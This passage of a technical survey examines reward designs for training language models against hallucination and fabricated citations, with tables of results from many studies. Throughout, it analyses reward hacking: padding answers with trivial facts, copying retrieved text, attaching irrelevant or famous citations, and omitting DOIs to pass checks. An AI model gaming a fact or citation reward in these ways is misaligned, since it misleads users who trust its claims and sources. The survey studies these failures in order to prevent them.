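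Chen and colleagues report that their models kept nearly as many correct claims as before. The models trained by Wang and colleagues lost many, although both teams used an all-or-nothing reward. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and required the evidence to support every claim. Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize claims that the evidence doesn't mention, so extra detail is less risky.

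An all-or-nothing reward also provides less training signal when answers are long. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, a ten-claim answer passes 60% of the time and a fifty-claim answer 8%. All the answers in a group of eight fifty-claim answers have a 53% chance of failing together, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

*Only Say What You Know* compared the two kinds of reward by training four models with each and scoring them on the same five benchmarks. The figures are average F1 scores, which combine precision with credit for supported claims up to a target number.

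| | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward is clearly better, and neither had much effect on the two smaller Qwen models. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, because removing 40% of the wrong claims while keeping the correct ones should have raised F1 noticeably. The team that ran the retest had its own method to promote and may have spent less effort tuning the others. Still, the retest suggests that the choice between a binary and a continuous reward matters less than the model and the training set-up.

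The team's own method uses the fact-checker to create training examples instead of rewards. VeriScore grades each step of a model's reasoning, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to rely only on the steps that passed. The model then learns by imitating these examples to label its own steps as reliable or unreliable and base its answer on the reliable ones. This raised F1 by 2.6 to 10.3 points over the models without this training.

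### Making one reward depend on the other

Adding a factual penalty to a usefulness reward requires someone to set an exchange rate between them. *Baichuan-M3* varies the rate with the quality of the answer. A language model first scores the answer against a list of medical criteria, which gives a task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ between 0 and 1. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right).$$

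The gate $\lambda$ is below 0.01 when the task reward is under 0.75, one half at 0.85 and above 0.99 from 0.95 upwards. The policy thus learns to give good medical answers before errors start to cost it much. The factual term is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\,\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}(c_k \text{ refuted or uncertain})}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where each $c_k$ stands for a cluster of claims with the same meaning, so repeating a fact in other words gains nothing. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer.

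These weights, which the report presents as a defence against dilution, offer little protection against new trivial facts. A sentence added as padding is very similar to the claim extracted from it, so that claim gets a high weight too. Adding ten distinct trivial truths would still cut the penalty in the ten-claim example from about 0.2 to about 0.1. Any protection against such padding has to come from the task reward.

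The gate can also give an answer with a higher task reward a lower total reward. When 20% of the weighted claims are unsupported, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 gets a total of 0.785, while one with a task reward of 0.95 gets 0.751. This happens only when more than 8% of the weighted claims are unsupported.

| | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
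| Without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The gated penalty nearly halved both kinds of error and lowered the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced errors about as much but greatly lowered the medical score. With no factual reward, the hallucination rate rose to about 8% as the medical score improved.

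Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, put the gate on the usefulness reward instead. Their detector marks any spans of text, $\hat S$, that the supplied source doesn't support, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if it marks nothing,} \\ -|\hat S|/|y| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They compared this with training on each reward alone and on a plain average of the two. The results are for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns give the percentage of outputs the detector flagged.

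| Training | Summaries flagged | Answers flagged | Creative writing | General requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training for writing quality alone more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported text and made the summaries steadily longer, while training against hallucination alone made them short. HARPO's summaries got longer for about 60 steps and then levelled off.

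It is less clear that the gate caused the improvement. Even without it, the plain average gives every unflagged answer at least 0.5 and every flagged answer less, so a well-written hallucination that is flagged never scores above a clean answer. HARPO also changed the order of the training data, starting with mostly creative prompts and ending with mostly factual ones. When the researchers kept the gate but mixed the data at random, the detector flagged 4.1% of summaries, no better than with the plain average. They ran each experiment once and used the same detector to supply the reward and evaluate the results.

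### Credit for sentences and tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, called its advantage, so a false sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. To fix this in reasoning models, Li and Ng proposed FSPO, which adjusts the credit sentence by sentence. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence and gives it +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, as with remarks such as "Wait". FSPO also adds the average of these scores to the reward for a correct final answer.

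FSPO then adjusts the advantage $A$ that GRPO computes for the whole response. It assigns $+|A|$ to supported sentences and $-|A|$ to contradicted ones, and leaves $A$ unchanged for neutral ones. Training therefore makes a false sentence less likely even when the final answer is right, and a true sentence more likely even when the final answer is wrong.

A sentence can still contain a true claim and a false one, and the verifier can be wrong. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, address both problems. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into atomic claims and records which tokens each claim came from. A verifier scores each claim between −1 (contradicted) and +1 (supported), which gives $r$. The program then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly moves, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence. The change in score,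 $\Delta$, sets a reliability weight, and the claim's tokens get a blend of the two signals:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right), \qquad \bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Suppose a response has $A = 1$ and the verifier scores one of its claims at −0.8. If removing the key sentence moves that score to 0, then $w$ is 0.96 and the claim's tokens get −0.73, so they become less likely. If removing the sentence leaves the score unchanged, $w$ is 0.31 and the tokens get +0.44, so the doubtful verdict only reduces the credit they would otherwise get.

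Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several methods and tested it on four hallucination benchmarks. FARCA averaged 25.4, compared with 23.2 for GRPO with only correctness and format rewards and 20.0 for FSPO. Spreading each verdict over the whole sentence lowered FARCA's score by about one point, as did treating every verdict as reliable. These are modest effects on a small model. FARCA also scored 63.2% on a maths test, compared with 54.8% for a model trained on maths alone. Better credit assignment for factual claims doesn't obviously explain that gap, so the training runs may have differed in some other way.

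Another comparison was slightly more favorable to FSPO. With Llama-3.2-3B, FSPO averaged 33.5% across five question sets, while correctness and format rewards alone averaged 32.6%. Researchers with competing methods ran both tests. Together, the results give little reason to expect much benefit from checking each sentence this way when a correctness reward is already available.

Results on LongFact got worse when Wang and colleagues verified every claim in the reasoning as well as the answer. They suspect the judge mistook tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, for final claims. Asking the model to summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary worked better.

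### What checking costs, and cheaper signals

The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check one answer. Meta's run needed about 16,000 answers (four for each of some 4,000 prompts), which would have taken more than 500 hours to check one at a time. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the model calls and searches in parallel. They used 32 high-end GPUs to check claims, as many as they used to train the policy.

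Different answers to one medical question share many claims, so *Baichuan-M3* stores the verdict on each claim and reuses it. The system looks up each new claim first by exact wording, then by meaning. As the store grew, the share of claims found there rose from below 40% to around 80%, and searches fell by about 85%. Matching by meaning sometimes treats two claims as the same when they differ only in the dose of a drug, which is a serious mistake in medicine.

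*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CorVer, which replaces the verifier with a word count. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur close together in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to nineteen and +0.1 for twenty or more. A separate reward covers the final answer.

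The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand. Only 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least twenty. The counts are a noisy signal, but training with them was fast. It took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes on one GPU across two Qwen3 models, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO and up to 19 hours for the other three methods tested. It also gave the highest accuracy, 35.5% compared with 32.0% for FSPO. Removing the counts while keeping the other rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.2% to 59.6%.

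CorVer has two drawbacks for preventing fabrication. It penalizes refusals as much as wrong answers, which encourages guessing. It also ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Einstein was born in Ulm" and "Einstein died in Ulm" get the same count. An invented paper that pairs a real researcher with their real field might well get a high count.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses no outside evidence. It trains probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and uses their output to reward the model for avoiding and correcting hallucinations. The paper presents this as an efficient alternative to an external judge and argues that the signal matches the model's beliefs well. But the probes would not catch a falsehood that the model firmly believes, and rewards based on a model's own consistency have the same weakness. Training might also change the internal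 activity until the probe no longer measures what it did at the start.

### When the verifier is wrong or finds nothing

Every claim-checking reward needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Suppose a policy makes 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the retrieved text is enough to confirm 60 of the true claims and refute 15 of the false ones. The rule determines how the reward treats the remaining 25 claims, 20 of which are true.

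| Rule | False claims caught | True claims penalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalise only contradicted claims | 15 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Penalise every claim without support | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

Chen and colleagues use the first rule, and *Baichuan-M3* and Wang and colleagues use the second. An invented reference usually passes the first rule because no web page contradicts it. In this example, half the penalties under the second rule fall on true claims, mostly obscure ones, so the policy learns to avoid the specialist details that an expert might want. CorVer has the same problem, since about a quarter of the sentences it penalises most are correct.

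Better retrieval reduces the problem under either rule. Chen and colleagues dropped any prompt for which they found fewer than three pages. But they collected the pages before training, using a known answer to the prompt as the search query, so the pages may contain no evidence for or against something new in the policy's response.

Errors also occur before a claim reaches the verifier. *Baichuan-M3*'s extraction model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers. A false claim that the extractor misses is not penalised, so training can favour wordings that it tends to miss. HARPO's detector identified 72% of the hallucinated responses in its main test, but only 61% of the hallucinated summaries.

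Under an all-or-nothing check, false alarms reward the policy for writing less, even if it never makes a mistake. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a fully accurate answer with five claims passes 90% of the time, but one with fifty claims passes only 36% of the time. A stricter verifier isn't always worse, though. Wang and colleagues got better results with GPT-OSS-120B than with a Gemini Flash model, which they attribute to GPT-OSS-120B being the stricter judge.

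### Checks to run during training

A developer can't detect the reward's failures from the reward itself, so they have to measure other things at each checkpoint. The easiest to measure are the numbers of supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals per prompt, and how often a judge prefers the model's answers to the starting model's.

| What changes | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims fall, supported claims hold steady | The policy is dropping errors |
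| Supported claims rise, preference falls | Padding |
| Both kinds of claim fall | Shorter answers or more refusals |

Adding the detail term in Meta's experiment produced the second pattern, and Wang and colleagues' models show the third. Precision rose in both cases, so anyone measuring only precision would have missed the problem.

The developer should also score a fixed set of answers with a second verifier that never contributes to the reward and that uses a different model and, if possible, different evidence. If the gain is large on the training verifier and small on the second one, the policy has mostly learned what the training verifier accepts. Meta's researchers evaluated with the original VeriScore models, which they had not used in training, but the method and search engine were the same, so the check was only partly independent.

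Test prompts should look like those that users write. Wang and colleagues trained one model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions.

Finally, people need to check some of the verifier's verdicts. Meta did not use human validation in its study because of the cost. A spot check is affordable if it covers single claims rather than whole answers. The sample should include claims that the verifier accepted, rejected and could not settle, as well as sentences from which the extractor took no claims. If people check 200 claims from one of these groups and find an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The developer should repeat the check late in training, on new answers. If people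 find more false claims among the accepted ones than they did at the start, the policy is learning to make false claims that the verifier accepts.

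## Rewarding citations that exist and support the claim

An answer can make only true claims and still cite papers that don't exist, and a verifier that looks only for contradictions will pass it. Citations therefore need their own checks, in four steps:

1. The title or identifier, such as a DOI or web address, leads to a real work.
2. The authors, year and venue match that work's record.
3. The cited passage supports the sentence.
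4. Every sentence that needs a source has one.

The first two checks need only a lookup, while the other two require reading. Only the fourth penalises a model for leaving citations out, so a model can increase a reward built from the first three by citing less.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined the usual measures of support for their benchmark, ALCE. The model receives retrieved passages of 100 words and cites them by number, so the first two steps hardly arise. An inference model $\phi(P, s)$ then gives 1 if the passages $P$ are enough to establish the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence $s_i$ that cites the passages $C_i$,

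$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A single citation $c$ is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the others don't need it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\},\, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation recall is the average over sentences, and citation precision is the average over citations.

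Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first cites two passages that together support it and one that adds nothing. The second cites one passage that supports it, the third cites one that doesn't, and the last cites nothing. Recall is 2 out of 4, and precision is 3 out of 5. Removing the bad citation from the third sentence raises precision to 3 out of 4 and leaves recall unchanged. Deleting the last two sentences raises recall to 100%.

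A system that copies the best retrieved passage and cites it scores almost perfectly on both measures. ALCE detects this only through its separate scores for fluency and correctness.

Selecting answers by their automatic score also exaggerates the improvement. In an ALCE experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and keeping the one with the highest citation recall raised the automatic score on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, by 8.6 points. Human annotators found a rise of 4.6 points. On ELI5, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. Training selects for the score much more strongly than choosing among four answers does, so it could exaggerate the improvement more.

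### Training on recall and precision

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned these measures into rewards for Llama-2-7B. They first trained the model to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. It then gained 0.2 for each key fact it included, each sentence its citations supported, and each relevant citation, and lost 0.2 for each key fact it missed, each sentence its citations didn't support, and each irrelevant citation.

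They applied the rewards in two stages. In the first, the model wrote answers sentence by sentence, a program kept the best-scoring continuations, and the model trained on the resulting answers. The second stage used PPO and assigned rewards to individual segments of each answer, as in Wu and colleagues' fine-grained feedback. For comparison, they also ran both stages with the rewards added into one score per answer. The table shows key facts included, citation recall and citation precision as percentages.

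| | ASQA | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 35.6, 74.8, 68.0 | 12.0, 49.7, 45.7 |
| One score per answer | 37.3, 74.9, 69.4 | 11.2, 55.6, 50.6 |
| Separate rewards | 40.1, 77.8, 76.3 | 11.5, 60.9, 60.2 |

The same inference model produced both the rewards and the test scores, so some of these gains may be illusory, like the gains from choosing among four answers. Citation scores stayed near 20% on a third set, whose answers are lists.

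Rewarding only correctness did not produce good citations. When Huang and colleagues trained on ASQA without the two citation rewards, citation recall was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% with all three rewards. The share of key facts in the answers was only one point higher without the citation rewards.

They also read 30 of the final model's answers. The percentages they report correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12 of these the model misread or wrongly combined passages, in six it cited an irrelevant passage, and in one it mixed up the passage numbers. Irrelevant citations could appear when retrieval found nothing useful, because the model then answered from memory and cited a passage anyway.

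A developer can also train a reward model to judge answers written from supplied documents. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one on 35,000 pairs of answers, which OpenAI's o3-mini had compared on hallucination, completeness, verbosity and attribution. This is a looser check than ALCE's. Attribution counted in only one of the three datasets, where it meant referring explicitly to the source, and the researchers instructed o3-mini to give it less weight than hallucination and completeness.

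The best existing reward model picked the same winner as o3-mini on 76% of test pairs, which the paper presents as a serious weakness of general-purpose reward models. But people agreed with o3-mini on only 81% of a sample, so unreliable labels from o3-mini may explain much of the reward model's disagreement.

### Rewards for search and deep-research agents

The simplest safeguard for search agents, including deep-research agents that write long reports, is to let them cite only sources they have retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper an author cited in a given passage. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar database, so it can't invent one. However, the target is the paper the original author cited, which sometimes doesn't support the sentence.

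Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward an agent for citing pages that support its claims. Their training questions require several linked facts, and a language model splits each question into single statements with the names left blank. The agent earns credit for a statement if its response fills in the names, the pages it cites support the completed statement, and other supported statements connect that statement to the final answer. The last condition denies credit for well-sourced facts unrelated to the answer. The judge considers at most 20 web addresses, so citing hundreds of pages doesn't help.

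If $R_0$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat R_r$ is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share in the group of samples, the reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_0 + 0.3\,R_0\,\hat R_r.$$

A wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it. A correct one earns 0.7 without sources and up to 1 with them.

The citation term also helped the agent find answers. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a 30-billion-parameter model with a long context answered 20.5% correctly before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training with a reward for correct answers alone, and 24.8% when the reward also included the citation term.

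*DR Tulu*, a deep-research model from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, writes long reports that have no single correct answer. Its citation reward has a term for existence, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, which is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet. For support, a judge gives each claim a recall $r$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 and a precision $p$ of 1 or 0, which combine as

$$f = \frac{2\,r\,p}{r + p},$$

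with $f = 0$ if both are zero. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge decides that it needs none, and 0 otherwise. This avoids ALCE's assumption that every sentence needs a source.

How a developer combines existence and support matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds them, using $\bar F_1$ for the average of $f$ over the claims:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

If $R_{\text{fmt}}$ works as it does in *DR Tulu*, an answer whose claims all need sources scores 0 when it cites none. Attaching a retrieved but irrelevant page to each claim raises the score to 0.4. The existence term thus rewards the policy for citing something even when it has no support. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would remove this incentive.

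*DR Tulu* may not have needed a separate citation reward. Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the reward, and performance was comparable. Most of the improvement came from scoring criteria that a language model wrote for each question and updated during training. These criteria can also penalise reward hacking as it appears, such as copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision, which also earns high citation scores on ALCE.

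### What a policy learns when nobody checks support

An even weaker reward gives credit for anything that looks like a citation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations. Strings in citation format rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. In one test set, all 12 case names found after training passed the format check. One was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program that extracted the names had shortened some of them, and the paper does not establish how many of the cases exist.

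Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured how often open models fabricated citations at several stages of training. The rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models. A preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, and not whether they existed, favoured the post-trained answers 86% of the time because they cited more. But the study didn't vary the training reward, and Naboulsi notes that plain instruction-following could produce the same results.

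A Stanford student project provides a small direct test of a reward for existence. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions from memory and list its references. A program looked up each reference in two bibliographic databases. With $V$ valid and $I$ invalid references out of $N$, and $k$ of the $|S|$ sentences uncited, the reward was

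$$R = \frac{V - 2I}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}, \qquad R = -1 \text{ if } N = 0.$$

The table compares 160 answers to 40 questions before training and at the best checkpoint.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References that failed the check | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Verified references | 168 | 287 |
| References per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| References with a DOI | 54% | 14% |

The model cited more real papers but gave fewer DOIs. The program could reject a real paper listed with the wrong DOI but accept the same paper by its title if no DOI was given. Since the DOIs were often wrong, some of the improvement may come from leaving them out. Without a DOI, readers also lose the easiest way to find the paper.

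The model also cited famous sources more often, with mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rising from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Citing them did not raise the reward, which fell more on this question than on any other. This is a single example, and Goyal did not measure relevance across the test.

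The formula would even give the maximum reward of 1 to an answer that cited the same famous paper after every sentence, whatever the sentences claimed. If every sentence has a reference and a share $v$ of the references is valid, the reward is $3v - 2$, which is higher than the −1 for citing nothing only when $v$ is above one third. Only 23% of the trained model's references were valid, so it would have scored higher without any. It probably didn't learn to omit them because it rarely produced an answer without references.

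Goyal checked for sparse citing. Before training, answers with a positive reward averaged only 2.5 references. After training they averaged 7.5, close to the overall figure. Judging by the percentages, this comparison covers only three answers before training and four after, too few to settle the matter. The project also trained each model only once per schedule. An untrained model with 70 billion parameters did better than the trained one, though 68.5% of its references still failed the check.

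### Checkers that reject real papers

Using a language model instead of a database lookup to check whether a reference exists can wrongly flag many real ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 real and corrupted references. Twelve language models working without search wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real references. A program that only looked up DOIs wrongly flagged 4%, but caught only 22% of the corrupted references. Most models had particular trouble with swapped authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

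False alarms were more common for recent papers. On real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the 12 models wrongly flagged about 60% or more of them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 7% and 12%. A policy trained against a checker with a high false alarm rate on recent papers would learn to avoid citing them.

With search tools, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the corrupted references but also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Since no database covers everything, Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or its details conflict with a record. Their system applies fixed rules first and passes only uncertain cases to a language model. The system caught 99% of corrupted references and flagged about 4% of real ones,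 though they designed its rules alongside the benchmark and call the result an upper bound.

False alarms also matter more as training reduces fabrication. In a September 2026 run, Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of corrupted references and flagged 16% of real ones. If 30% of a policy's references are fabricated, about 29% of the penalties from such a checker fall on real papers. Once fabrications drop to 2%, that share rises to about 90%. The policy can then gain more by avoiding papers the checker doesn't recognise than by removing the last fabrications. Giving zero reward instead of a penalty when the checker can't tell whether a reference is real would weaken that incentive.

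Hosted models can also change during a project. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the benchmark's real references in May and 15% in September, so a developer should save the checker's verdicts on a fixed set of references and rerun the checker on that set.

### Repairing references after generation

An alternative to training is to check the references after the model has written them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents with web search. Across these systems, between 3% and 13% of the cited links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the pages never existed.

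They then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions.

| | Dead links before | Dead links after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These reductions are far larger than the one from the Stanford project, but the models had web search and the test was easier, since it checked only whether a link worked. GPT-5.1's figure probably overstates the improvement. The paper also classes 1.8% of the model's final links as likely hallucinated and defines such links as a subset of dead ones, so at least 1.8% should have been counted as dead. The tool couldn't determine whether another 10% to 20% of links worked, usually because a site blocked it or required payment.

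The models may also have cited less with the tool. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with it, compared with 46 in a larger test without it, and Claude went from 28 to 18. The question samples differed, so this comparison is rough. Fixing citations also depends on the model acting on the tool's results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

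Wrong details in citations are easier to prevent than to correct. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had a language model search the DBLP bibliography for works described in phrases such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model chose a record, and a program copied it directly into the reference list. This method produced perfect entries 83% of the time, compared with 28% when the model used ordinary web search and wrote the entries itself. None of the copied entries had corrupted details, but 16% described the wrong paper, mostly because the request was ambiguous.

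Support is harder to add after an answer is written. In the ALCE experiments, ChatGPT answered ASQA questions from memory, and the best-matching passage was then attached to each sentence. Citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% when ChatGPT wrote from the passages. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct but resembled nothing in the retrieved text.

Repair works better on answers that a model wrote from sources. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) tested fine-tuning and a later step that refines the citations, separately and together. These are the ALCE scores for Llama-2-7B.

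| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted with examples | 15.8% | 39.1% |
| Prompted, then refined | 28.3% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then refined | 48.3% | 66.6% |

Fine-tuning mainly improved recall, and refinement mainly improved precision. Fine-tuning helped the newer Llama-3-8B less, raising its recall from 43% to 49%, but refinement then added another 13 points of precision. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a small add-on model that supplies citations for finished answers. On answers from Llama-3.1-70B, its citations had 66% precision and 55% recall, compared with 58% and 61% for the large model's own citations.

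A developer who can train the model and look up sources when it answers has good reason to do both. Training can teach the model to write sentences that its sources support and to cite them, while a lookup at the end catches dead links and wrong details. Someone who can't train the model can still use a lookup to repair its citations. If the model must answer offline, training is the only option, and the Stanford result suggests that a small model would still invent most of its references.

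If the repair step deletes an invented reference but keeps the sentence, it turns a fabricated citation into an unsupported claim, which is harder for a reader to spot. The model should instead look for a real source and, if it finds none, remove the sentence or say that it has no source for the claim.
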